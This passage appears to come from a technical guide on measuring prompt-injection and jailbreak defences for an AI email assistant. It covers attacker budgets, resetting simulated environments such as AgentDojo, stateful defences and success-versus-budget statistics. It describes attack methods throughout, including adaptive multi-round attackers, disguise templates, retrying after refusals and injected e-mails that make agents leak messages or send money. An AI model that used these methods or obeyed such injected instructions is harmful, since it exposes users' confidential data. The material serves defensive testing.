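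An attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the number of responses could account for the whole gap. GCG clearly had the smaller budget in responses, but its 500 optimisation steps may well have given it the larger budget in computation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take one response for each of 392 intermediate strings that GCG produces.

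They also checked whether the decoding settings mattered by taking 49 responses under every setting for each of 100 requests. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. With more randomness, the chance of success per response fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above it. Even a slight chance per response makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

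Defences can differ in the same way. Suppose defence A leaks the message on every attempt in 20 of the 100 scenarios and never in the others, while defence B leaks it on one attempt in five in every scenario. With one attempt per scenario, both score about 20%. With 49 attempts, A stays at 20% and B rises to nearly 100%. A test with one attempt per scenario would not show this difference, even though the budgets matched.

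A tester needs to know how much repetition achieves without any clever attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of unmodified requests sent once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent 160 of those requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In the earlier comparison, the best of the 17 methods scored 0.88 on that model, and most scored below 0.6.

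The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, and some of the requests were fairly harmless. The repeated requests also ran at an unusually high temperature (the main setting for randomness) of 2.0. Nguyen and colleagues got a smaller but still large effect at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. According to the judge that gave the lowest of their three figures, none of the requests succeeded with one response each, and half succeeded with 100 responses each. An informal check by hand gave a share of about 42%.

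They recommend comparing an attack that gets five responses per request with the plain request sent once and sent five times. In the mailbox example, the plain request is an undisguised e-mail asking the assistant to forward the confidential message, sent as many times as the adaptive attacker is allowed to try. If repeating that e-mail breaches A in 20 scenarios and the adaptive attacker breaches A in 24, the test has mostly shown that A fails when someone keeps asking.

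### A ranking that reversed

A change of budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks as well as widen the gap between them. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with a method called rewriting, in which the model rephrases a request step by step until an answer gets through. The target was Vicuna. In the main test, DeepInception had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of the 50 requests, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. In the follow-up, DeepInception had five responses and succeeded on 66%, while rewriting had one search of up to five rounds and succeeded on 16%.

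Rewriting had fewer responses and only one starting point instead of five, so a poor start could spoil the whole search. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of these two changes. They also didn't repeat the complete experiment, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary from run to run. Even the follow-up didn't equalise everything, because rewriting makes extra calls to rephrase requests and check for refusals.

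The experiment ranked attacks on one small model, so it is only indirect evidence about defences. But it shows that which attack was stronger depended on the budget and how the attacker could divide it. A tester who runs five independent searches against defence A and one long search against defence B has therefore not matched the budgets, even if the number of attempts is the same.

### Matching queries in practice

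Luo and Han built matched budgets into CASCADE, their framework for testing combinations of jailbreak defences. They sort 19 attacks into five groups and give all attacks in a group the same number of queries to the target for each request:

| Group of attacks | Queries per request |
|---|---|
| Strings optimised on open models and reused on others | 15 |
| Templates that dictate the style of the answer | 5 |
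| Templates that give the model a persona | 5 |
| Templates that disguise the request, for example as a coding task | 36 |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | 80 |

A request counts as breached if any query succeeds. Each budget is divisible by the attack's number of variants, so every variant is sent equally often, and an attack with more variants repeats each one fewer times. In the 36-query group, for example, an attack that translates the request into nine languages sends each translation four times, while an attack with three templates sends each one 12 times.

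Every group also includes a baseline of plain requests with the same number of queries. On GPT-4o, all three persona templates scored 0% while plain requests scored 7%, probably because developers have trained newer models to resist well-known personas. Luo and Han dropped the whole group.

Attacks in the same group get the same number of queries, but that number differs between groups. The best disguise template had an average success rate of 92.5% over six models with 36 queries, and the best style template averaged 49.5% with 5. The success rate of plain requests rose from 23% with 5 queries to 34% with 36, so some of the difference between the templates comes from the extra queries.

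The budgets also count only queries to the target. For DSN, one of the attacks that uses optimised strings, Luo and Han produced two strings on Vicuna and three on Llama 2, then used them against those two models and four others. DSN succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 2 and 30% of requests to a Llama 3.1 model. Other differences between the models may explain some of that gap, since DSN also reached 94% on GPT-3.5, which wasn't used to produce the strings. Still, the attacker had access to Llama 2's gradients beforehand, and the 15 queries don't include the work of producing the strings.

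These omissions do less harm when comparing defences, because Luo and Han ran the same five attacks against every defence and kept each attack's query budget fixed. They limited queries because calls cost money and a long series of suspicious ones may get the attacker caught.

### Uneven attempts in a public contest

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe produced a much-simplified ranking of 13 models by the share of attempts that succeeded, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing by the number of attempts corrects for unequal budgets only if an attempt on one model is worth about the same as an attempt on another, but the participants, not the organisers, decided how to distribute attempts among the models.

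Participants made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an average of about 21,000 across all models. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main waves, after many participants had practised in the first. Participants could also choose their scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents using ordinary tools and 2.5% on coding agents, so a model attacked more often on coding would look safer. Three models couldn't process images, so they were not tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen.

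Participants also varied in skill and experience, and they could reuse an attack that worked on one model against the next. For several models, successes rose more steeply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an effective strategy and reused it. Removing duplicates also affects the count, since a participant who sends the same text ten times has used ten attempts but appears in the data with one.

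Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge the uneven effort but argue that the ranking still reflects the models. Most models had 130 to 160 different attackers, and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. Each participant saw the models under random names, which limits favouritism. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout.

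This is convincing for the large differences. Gemini's rate is 17 times Opus's, and 1.6 times as many attempts can hardly explain that. It is less convincing for models with similar rates, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Unequal numbers of attempts affect the share of scenarios breached more, because every additional attempt is another chance to breach a new scenario. Attackers breached Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37, but they might have breached Opus in some of the remaining 24 if they had made the 7,600 extra attempts that Gemini received.

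The organisers also ran a test with nearly equal budgets. They collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one again on every model, leaving out only the computer-screen attacks for models that can't process images. Opus was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest, with 45% succeeding, compared with 53% for the open model Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. This comparison is also biased, because 344 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini and only 44 against Opus. But Opus is the most robust model in both rankings, and that conclusion seems safe, while the rankings disagree about which model is weakest.

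### Whether to limit the attacker at all

Nasr and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. An attack that fails under a tight limit may have failed because of the limit, not the defence, and a developer who picks the limit can make almost any defence look good. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a defence tested under a limit that seems realistic this year may not protect anyone in three years.

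The contest supports their position because its results show how much attackers can gain by sharing attacks. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Breaking Opus took a lot of work, but anyone who obtains those attacks can use them on other models with almost no extra work. A test that gives every attacker a small budget and no earlier attacks would not measure this.

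A comparison of defences measures how much effort an attack takes. Participants broke all 13 models, so a test of only whether a model can be broken would have found no difference between them. But a successful attack took about 12 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 on Opus. That difference matters to a company that can notice and stop an attacker somewhere between 12 and 200 attempts.

I think both positions are right about different resources. Nobody outside can stop an attacker from running a private search for another week, so the engineers should allow the attacker plenty of computation and plenty of tokens for the attacking model. But the company can see the e-mails that reach a mailbox and act on them, so a limit on the number of attempts is realistic as long as the company watches for repeated attacks.

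Limits on the attacker's budget are meant for comparing A and B. A tester who only wants to refute a claim that nothing gets past A's filter doesn't need a limit. If a single leak would be disastrous and the likely attackers are patient and well funded, the limit should be so high that a test with it is nearly the same as a test without one.

### Choosing the upper limit

The engineers can start by estimating what an outsider could do before anyone intervened. Suppose the company has 2,000 employees, and an attacker could send each of them five e-mails without raising an alarm. These count as 10,000 attempts against the same defence, because what the attacker learns from one employee's assistant applies to all the others. Dziemian and colleagues similarly note that even a low success rate is a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day.

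The limit also has to leave the attacker enough time to learn. The steeper rises in the contest came after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts per model, or roughly 110 to 240 per scenario if participants spread them evenly over the 37 scenarios. In the 500-round attack campaigns from the first section, the strongest model-based defences collapsed only after round 247. A limit of 50 would have missed both. The engineers can check the limit for their own attacker by running a pilot on a few scenarios and leaving those out of the test. If the attacker is still succeeding steadily when the pilot ends, the limit is too low to show what the attacker can do, though it may still be right for a company that expects to catch attackers early.

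With 100 scenarios, two defences and 300 attempts per scenario against each defence, the full test could take 60,000 attempts, or fewer if runs stop at the first success. A complete log contains the result for every smaller number of attempts, so it is better to set the limit too high than too low. If 60,000 is more than the engineers can run, they should drop the same scenarios for both defences or lower the limit for both before they see any results.

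## Resetting the simulated environment between attempts

Each of the 60,000 attempts in the mailbox test is a fresh chance to succeed only if it starts from the same mailbox. The assistant reads, sends and deletes mail as it works, and those changes carry over to the next attempt unless the engineers reset the whole simulated environment. They have to reset the mail, files, accounts and the assistant's memory.

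### How AgentDojo builds a scenario

AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI extended, is a good example of mock state. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave the first version four simulated environments:

| Environment | Example of a user's task | Example of an attacker's goal | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (e-mail, calendar, cloud drive) | Count today's appointments | Send a security code from the inbox to the attacker | 240 |
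| Slack (team messaging, web pages) | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link | 105 |
| Travel | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris | 140 |
| Banking | Pay a bill | Send the attacker as much money as possible | 144 |

Each environment is a collection of data objects in a program. The workspace, for example, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all filled with invented data. The agent's tools are functions that read or change this data. Some of the data, such as the body of an e-mail, contains placeholders for attack text. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

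To load a case, the framework fills the placeholders with the attack. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, and the framework places the attack in data that those calls return, so a competent agent will encounter it. The agent then receives the user's request and works until it finishes. Afterwards, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal. Both functions can compare the environment before and after the run. They are written in ordinary code because a language model judge might be misled by the same injection as the agent.

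Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a test's outcome as the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation is in the database.

This only works if the simulated tools change the state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that in MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system, the test program checks the format of a write request and returns a success message to the agent without changing any record. If the mailbox had a send tool like that, a check of the sent folder would never find a leak, and both defences would score 0%.

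The final state can also miss a message that the agent sent and then deleted. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which tests 13 models on AgentDojo, therefore judges attacks by the record of tool calls as well as the final state.

### What happens without a reset

If the engineers run repeated attempts in the same mailbox, old attack e-mails pile up. By the fiftieth attempt, the assistant may find 50 of them, and several together may cause a success. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time, compared with about 48% overall. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this may be because the attacker controls so much of what the agent reads there. Leftover e-mails could also make the attacker's job harder, if a mailbox full of crude attacks makes the assistant more cautious. The effect differs between the defences, because A's filter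 keeps out some of the e-mails that would pile up when B is tested.

An attack can't succeed if it needs a file or message that was deleted during an earlier attempt. If the assistant deletes the confidential message on the third of 300 attempts, perhaps because the user asked it to tidy the inbox, the remaining 297 attempts can't succeed, but they will be logged as attacks that the defence resisted. One of CAISI's attacker goals was to e-mail the user's five largest files to an outsider and then delete the originals. CAISI tried this and four other goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Such a figure is meaningful only if the files are restored before every attempt.

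Anthropic advises developers that when an agent fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken. In a security test, a missing file is hard to notice because the obvious explanation for an attack that fails every time is that the defence is good.

Finally, a leak from an earlier attempt can count as a new success. Suppose an attack succeeds on the seventh of ten attempts, and the leaked message stays in the sent folder. A check that only looks for such a message will report success on attempts seven to ten, so the measured success rate is 40% instead of 10%. Stopping at the first success prevents this within a scenario, but not between defences. If defence A's test leaves leaked messages in 24 mailboxes and defence B's test reuses those mailboxes, the check will count 24 breaches against B before any new attack is run.

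B's second model takes time to check outgoing mail, so a stolen message may still be in the queue when the success check runs. The check then records the attack as a failure, and the message goes out during the next attempt.

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) reproduced this problem with fixed tool calls from AgentDojo and a small local service. In each of 200 pairs of runs, the first run called the service to store a value, either immediately or after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. The second run started with fresh task data but used the same service. In all 150 pairs with a delay, the late write changed the second run's score. When the researchers waited for the write to finish, restored the service and checked it, this happened in none of the 200 pairs. They added the delays deliberately, so the experiment shows how the fault works but doesn't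 measure how common it is.

### The reset procedure

Before the test, the engineers should confirm that each attack goal is achievable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo does this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request. If, with the defences off, the assistant can't forward the confidential message even when its user asks, the scenario provides little evidence about A or B.

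The engineers can then follow the same steps for every attempt:

1. **Take a snapshot.** Build the scenario once and save everything that an attempt could change: mail, files, accounts, permissions, the search index, the assistant's memory and the simulated date.
2. **Restore it.** Make sure that nothing from the last attempt is still running, then load the snapshot.
3. **Verify it.** Compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any of the data changes, and compare it with the snapshot's. If they differ, don't start the attempt.
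4. **Run the success check before the attack.** It must report that nothing has leaked. If it reports a leak, either the restore failed or the check is wrong.
5. **Log the seed and the clock.** The seed is the number that starts the program's random choices. Record it with the simulated time, then place the attacker's e-mail and start the assistant.
6. **Wait, then score.** Let any queued mail go out or fail, run the success check and save the final state.

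The snapshot should include the clock because many requests depend on the date. If the user asks about today's mail and the clock has moved on by a day, the assistant may never open the attacker's e-mail. The random seed should change between attempts. Restoring it along with the mailbox could make the assistant repeat the same choices, in which case 300 attempts would provide no more evidence than one.

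The engineers need to wait for queued mail before scoring, because cancelling a leak that B had already approved would make B look safer than it is. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, all 150 delayed writes counted as successes when the researchers waited for them and as failures when they cancelled them.

### Finding leaks between attempts

Even a careful reset can miss something. *Ouroboros* (2026) reports two such faults in benchmarks of a coding agent. In one benchmark, the agent could access the operator's home directory, so retries could leave files on a real desktop. In another, resetting a virtual machine changed its network address, but part of the test program kept using the old one. The developers fixed this by updating and checking the address after every reset. The mailbox's search index could similarly go out of date and return an attack e-mail that is no longer in the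 inbox.

Testers also need to know what the agent can read outside its own environment. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, discarded its first results after an audit found that agents could read files outside their task folder, including hidden answers. Its test program now records a failure when isolation is unavailable, rather than running the agent without it.

Resetting the environment cannot remove what an agent leaves on the public internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used. The simulated mailbox should therefore have no connection to outside services except the models it needs.

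Changing the order of attempts is a good test for leakage. When Casheekar and Tangirala reversed the order of the runs in each pair, the number of affected pairs fell from 150 to zero. The engineers can't shuffle an adaptive attacker's attempts during the attack, because each e-mail depends on the response to the previous one. But they can save the e-mails and replay them later in random order, each in a restored mailbox. If an e-mail succeeds more often after certain others, something is probably carrying over between attempts.

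One failed replay doesn't prove a leak, because the assistant's behaviour varies. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times each against the model each sequence had originally beaten, using a fresh session for every input, and 67% of the replays succeeded. The engineers should repeat each order several times and compare the success rates.

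Two other tests take little effort. The engineers can put a harmless e-mail in the mailbox straight after a successful attack. Any success they then record must come from something left over from an earlier attempt or from a faulty check. They can also use a scripted agent that always makes the same choices. For this second test, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) requires five restored copies and one uninterrupted run to finish in an identical state with the same grade.

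Published benchmarks rarely document this level of checking. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public descriptions of ten agent benchmarks and found that eight clearly explained what the testers reset or deliberately kept. Only three gave clear evidence for counting runs as separate trials, and six did not say what happened to unfinished operations before scoring. Only one person coded the descriptions. The developers may also have safeguards that they haven't described, so the findings are evidence of poor documentation, not of wrong scores.

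### What starts fresh and what carries over

The attacker is the main exception to the reset. An adaptive attacker should keep its notes from one attempt to the next, as a real one would. For defences that don't depend on history, the rules are:

| Item | Between attempts | Before testing the other defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, files, accounts and clock | Restore | Restore |
| Assistant's conversation and memory | Restore | Restore |
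| Attacker's notes | Keep within one run | Return to the agreed starting notes |
| Engineers' log | Keep, hidden from attacker and assistant | Keep, hidden from attacker and assistant |

Engineers can test each defence with separate copies of the attacking program that share no storage, so that notes from the test of defence A don't carry over to the test of defence B.

*Adaptive Adversaries* also resets the defender but not the attacker. A language model attacks another model for up to 15 rounds, keeping its earlier inputs, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender starts a new session each round and sees nothing from earlier rounds. Its tasks across the 21 scenarios include reviewing expenses and sorting support tickets. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

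If Jain and colleagues had scored only the first round, they would have found almost nothing:

| Defender | Contests lost by round 1 | Contests lost by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Some of this increase could come from repetition alone, so they ran a control on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same 15 attempts but no history won none of 36. The sample is small, and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Even so, clearing the attacker's history after every attempt would probably have hidden most of the weaknesses in those scenarios.

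Starting a new session was enough to reset the defender in this study, because it had no tools and its answers changed nothing outside the conversation. Resetting the mailbox requires the full procedure.

Clearing the defender's memory between attempts is realistic when the attacker can open a new chat at will. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) describes an automated jailbreak method that removes each refused exchange from the target's conversation while the attacker keeps a short note of why it failed. An attacker who can only send e-mails cannot clear the assistant's memory this way. If the product remembers earlier e-mails, a test that always clears its memory does not test the product as deployed.

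Jain and colleagues found that, with the attacker's instructions unchanged, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests against defenders that started fresh each round and 31.5% against defenders that remembered earlier rounds. Most of the difference came from one scenario, in which the defender extracts tasks from a meeting transcript and successes fell from 13 of 18 to one of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, successes fell only from 18 of 36 to 16. Memory can evidently be a strong defence, but these results don't show that it usually is.

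### Defences that depend on history

Some defences work only because they keep a record of earlier interactions. They may limit how many messages a sender can deliver, ban senders after repeated offences or become stricter with each odd request. *CoopGuard* (2026), a defence for language models, bases each decision partly on past interactions and its own earlier actions.

Researchers developed many of the methods for detecting repeated queries in order to protect classifiers, such as programs that recognise images. An attacker searching for an input that fools a classifier tends to send many similar queries. As *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains, a typical defence stores past queries and compares each new one with them. If the similarity passes a threshold, the defence rejects the query or bans the account.

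Resetting after every attempt disables a defence that relies on stored queries. The detector in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) works on groups of $k+1$ queries and can raise at most one alarm per group. If a tester empties the store after each query, no group contains more than one query, so the detector can't raise an alarm for any $k \geq 1$. The defence would then wrongly appear useless.

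For a defence like this, the engineers need to test a campaign, meaning everything that one attacker does from a fresh start until the budget runs out or the attack succeeds. They restore the snapshot before each campaign and don't reset anything until it ends. Attack e-mails may pile up and deleted files stay deleted, as they would in a real mailbox. The success check still has to ignore anything that was in the sent folder when the campaign began.

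A campaign of 300 attempts counts as one result, because each attempt can affect the next. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend analysing connected runs as a group unless the analysis models the connection between them. In the mailbox test, the engineers could run one campaign per scenario against each defence and report how many of the 100 campaigns ended in a leak.

Evaluators also have to decide how many identities the attacker has. If defence A blocks a sender after three suspicious e-mails, an attacker with 100 addresses can send 300 of them instead of three. The 2022 study of adversarial reprogramming treats all of an attacker's queries as coming from one user for simplicity, but acknowledges that a real attacker would open a new account after a ban and that the defender wouldn't be able to link the two accounts. This simplification probably makes a defence that tracks accounts look better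 than it is. The attacker's budget should therefore include the number of addresses, which has to be the same for A and B.

A defence can compare messages from all senders instead of relying on accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tests both a single record for all requests and a separate record for each group of requests that the defence can see belong together. A shared record can link the same attack from 100 addresses, but it may also mistake similar innocent messages for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are so alike that a similarity detector may flag them as an attack. In a mailbox, weekly reports and automatic receipts could cause the same problem. Each campaign should therefore include ordinary mail so the engineers can count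 how much of it the defence blocks.

The simulated clock has to move during a campaign. If A accepts five e-mails a day from each sender and the clock stands still, an attacker with one address gets only five e-mails through. If the engineers spread the same campaign over 60 simulated days, the attacker gets 300 through. Both defences need the same schedule, and it should reflect how long a real attacker could continue unnoticed.

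Memory of earlier tasks can also make an assistant easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the assistant chooses its tools before it reads any outside data. An assistant that has chosen only to read mail can't follow an injected instruction to send any. But if a user gives the assistant several tasks without clearing its memory, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait for a task that does require sending mail. The researchers note that AgentDojo doesn't cover this case. To test for it, the engineers would have to include several user requests in each campaign and keep the assistant's memory between them.

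If either A or B depends on history, the engineers should run the campaign test on both, with the same number of addresses and the same schedule. They can also run the test with a reset after every attempt and report that result separately, as it applies to an attacker whom the defence can't recognise from one e-mail to the next.

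## Plotting success against budget

Once every attempt starts from the same mailbox, the engineers' log shows which attempt first got the confidential message out in each scenario. From that log they can draw a success-versus-budget curve for each defence. The horizontal axis is the budget $k$, here a number of attempts, and the height of the curve is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaches within $k$ attempts:

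$$F(k) = \frac{\text{number of scenarios with } T_d \le k}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the number of scenarios, and $T_d$ is the number of the first successful attempt in scenario $d$. Later attempts can't undo a leak, so the curve never falls. An attack success rate given as a share of scenarios is one point on this curve, and it means little unless the tester also states the budget. Engineers can use the same log to plot success against queries, tokens or money if they recorded them.

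### Repeating one attack

The easiest attacker to analyse sends the same e-mail again and again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the first $k$ all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of a breach within $k$ attempts is the one already used to explain the 5% and 1% figures:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At first this is close to $kp$, so ten attempts at 0.1% each give about 1%. Later the curve flattens.

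The engineers don't know $p$, but they can send the e-mail $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. If they put $c/n$ into the formula in place of $p$, the result is too low on average when $k$ is more than 1. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so underestimating $p$ lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

A better method is to imagine drawing $k$ of the $n$ attempts at random and to work out how often the draw contains a success. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

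$$\hat F(k) = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With two successes in ten attempts, the counting method's estimate for five attempts is $1 - 56/252$, or 77.8%. Putting 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 67.2%. The counting method is right on average for every $k$ up to $n$, but it can't be used for larger $k$.

The engineers have to apply the formula to each scenario separately and then average the results, for reasons given below. They also have to make all $n$ attempts, even after one succeeds. Stopping at the first success biases this estimate upward, though it saves money and is fine for other purposes. For an e-mail that works 1% of the time, stopping at the first success and then using the formula gives an average estimate of 4.7% for a single attempt, because runs that succeed early have few attempts and so a high success rate.

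### When the attacker learns

The counting method assumes that any $k$ of the $n$ attempts could equally well have come first. This assumption fails for an adaptive attacker, whose later e-mails depend on earlier results. Suppose the attacker fails 247 times against defence B, finds an e-mail that works on attempt 248, and succeeds with it every time up to attempt 300. From these 53 successes in 300 attempts, the formula gives an 86% chance of a breach within ten attempts, although the attacker actually needed 248.

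For an adaptive attacker, the engineers should instead record the budget used at the first verified success, which gives one number per run. Some runs will reach the limit of 300 attempts without a success. Statisticians call these runs censored, because we know only that a breach would have taken more than 300 attempts. Recording them as successes at attempt 300 makes the defence look weaker than it was. Leaving them out is worse, because it removes the scenarios in which the defence held.

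If every run has the same limit, the curve needs no special method, because the engineers can simply count the scenarios breached by each attempt. Runs that end at different points need the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early. Let $n_j$ be the number of runs still going just before attempt $j$, and $d_j$ the number of those that first succeed at attempt $j$. Then

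$$\hat F(k) = 1-\prod_{j \le k}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

In an example with ten runs and a limit of 50 attempts, the attacker succeeds in three runs, at attempts 4, 12 and 30, and a server failure ends another after attempt 20. Ten runs were still going at the first success, nine at the second and seven at the third, so the share still unbreached is $\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{6}{7}$, or 68.6%, and the share breached is 31.4%. Counting the interrupted run as a successful defence would make the breached share 30%, and dropping it would make it 33.3%.

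This works only if the runs that end early are no harder or easier than the rest. Runs cut off by a server failure probably meet that condition. But if the attacking program gives up when it makes no progress, it abandons the hard scenarios. The estimator would then treat attacks on those scenarios as if they would have succeeded at the same rate as attacks on the easier ones still running, making the defence look weaker than it is.

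*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports real data that include censored runs. An attacking program tried to extract three secrets from a model's system prompt, sending ten attacks per round. Each run ended after 500 rounds, or earlier if a response scored at least 0.9 on a leak scale from 0 to 1, which in practice meant leaking all three secrets.

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
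|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Stated priority of system prompt over user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on outgoing text | None in 500 |
| All of these combined | None in 500 |

The five defences that broke lasted 139 rounds on average, but that average leaves out the two best defences. Counting those two as broken at round 500 raises the average to 242, a figure that depends on the 500-round limit. The median, 247, stays the same whatever would have happened after round 500. The table doesn't give a curve of success against budget for any one defence, because each of the five broke in a single extended campaign. A second campaign against the markers might have taken 40 rounds or 200.

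The curve also depends on what counts as success. Within 25 rounds, all five defences that later broke had leaked something, with scores from 0.05 to 0.7, but none had reached 0.9. The attacker had therefore beaten five of the seven defences by round 25 if any leak counts, but none if success requires a score of 0.9. The researchers also tested the full combination without its outgoing filter, which left it relying mostly on the model. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, never scoring above 0.10. The paper concludes that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but this one broke only if minor leaks count, and by the stricter criterion it belongs with the censored runs.

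### Two defences whose curves cross

In the engineers' first summary, the attack success rate was 5% for defence A and 1% for defence B. Suppose both figures now come from one attempt per scenario under identical conditions, so the comparison at one attempt is fair. Suppose also that A always leaks the message in five of the 100 scenarios and never in the others, while B has a 1% chance of leaking it on each attempt in every scenario.

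| Attempts per scenario | Breached against A | Breached against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 5% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 5% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 5% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 5% | 95.1% |

After one attempt, A looks five times worse than B. The curves cross at the sixth attempt, and by the hundredth an attacker has breached B in nearly two thirds of the scenarios but A in only the same five.

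One attempt per scenario can't show whether a defence always fails in a few scenarios or occasionally fails in all of them, but a second attempt helps. Against defence A, the second attempt breaches the same five scenarios as the first. Against a defence that fails 5% of the time in every scenario, the two attempts together would breach about ten different scenarios.

The engineers can also use the shape of the curve to work out what to repair. A's five failures may have something in common, perhaps that the attack arrives in an attachment that the filter doesn't read. If so, the engineers can fix the filter and test those five scenarios again. Knowing which scenarios failed would help much less with B, since any scenario can fail.

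Which defence the company should buy depends on how persistent its attackers are. If some send only one e-mail and the rest send 100, A is safer on average when more than about 6% of them send 100. This assumes that attackers don't choose their scenario. An attacker who knows A's five weak scenarios, and is happy with any of those messages, will succeed on the first try.

### Why an average chance misleads

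Most defences probably fall between A and B, with some scenarios much harder than others. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.10 in half the scenarios and 0.005 in the other half. Within 20 attempts, the attacker breaches 87.8% of the easier half and 9.5% of the harder half, which is 48.7% overall. Putting the average chance per attempt, 0.0525, into $1-(1-p)^k$ predicts 66.0%.

Repeated successes in an easy scenario raise the average without breaching any new scenario. As a result, when scenarios differ in difficulty and attempts within each are independent, the average always predicts too many breaches for more than one attempt. The counting method therefore has to be applied to each scenario separately.

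Published results show the same pattern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives success rates after 1 and 15 attempts with the 1,130 contest injections. Anthropic adopted this benchmark partly because it separates models better at low attempt counts than the one it replaced. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from the published figures and show what the rate after 15 attempts would be if every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success.

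| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 | Range allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.2–3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 6.5–7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% | 37.2–38.1% |

Rounding matters a lot for the smallest figure, since 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. All three published rates are below the predicted range, but Opus 5's is only just below it and so is weak evidence. OpenAI's Sol is the clear case. Both of its figures would fit a 14% chance of success per attempt in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, though many other patterns would fit equally well.

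The gap between two models also depends on the number of attempts. After one attempt, Sol's success rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 (between 12 and 21 times, allowing for rounding). After 15 attempts it is ten times as high, which is the comparison Anthropic quotes.

The card's tests with more attempts provide stronger evidence. Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, carried out the attacks in coding and computer use, and professional testers carried them out in browser use. The results here are for Opus 5 when it reasons before answering and has no additional safeguards. The last column is again a calculation.

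| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Predicted from an equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

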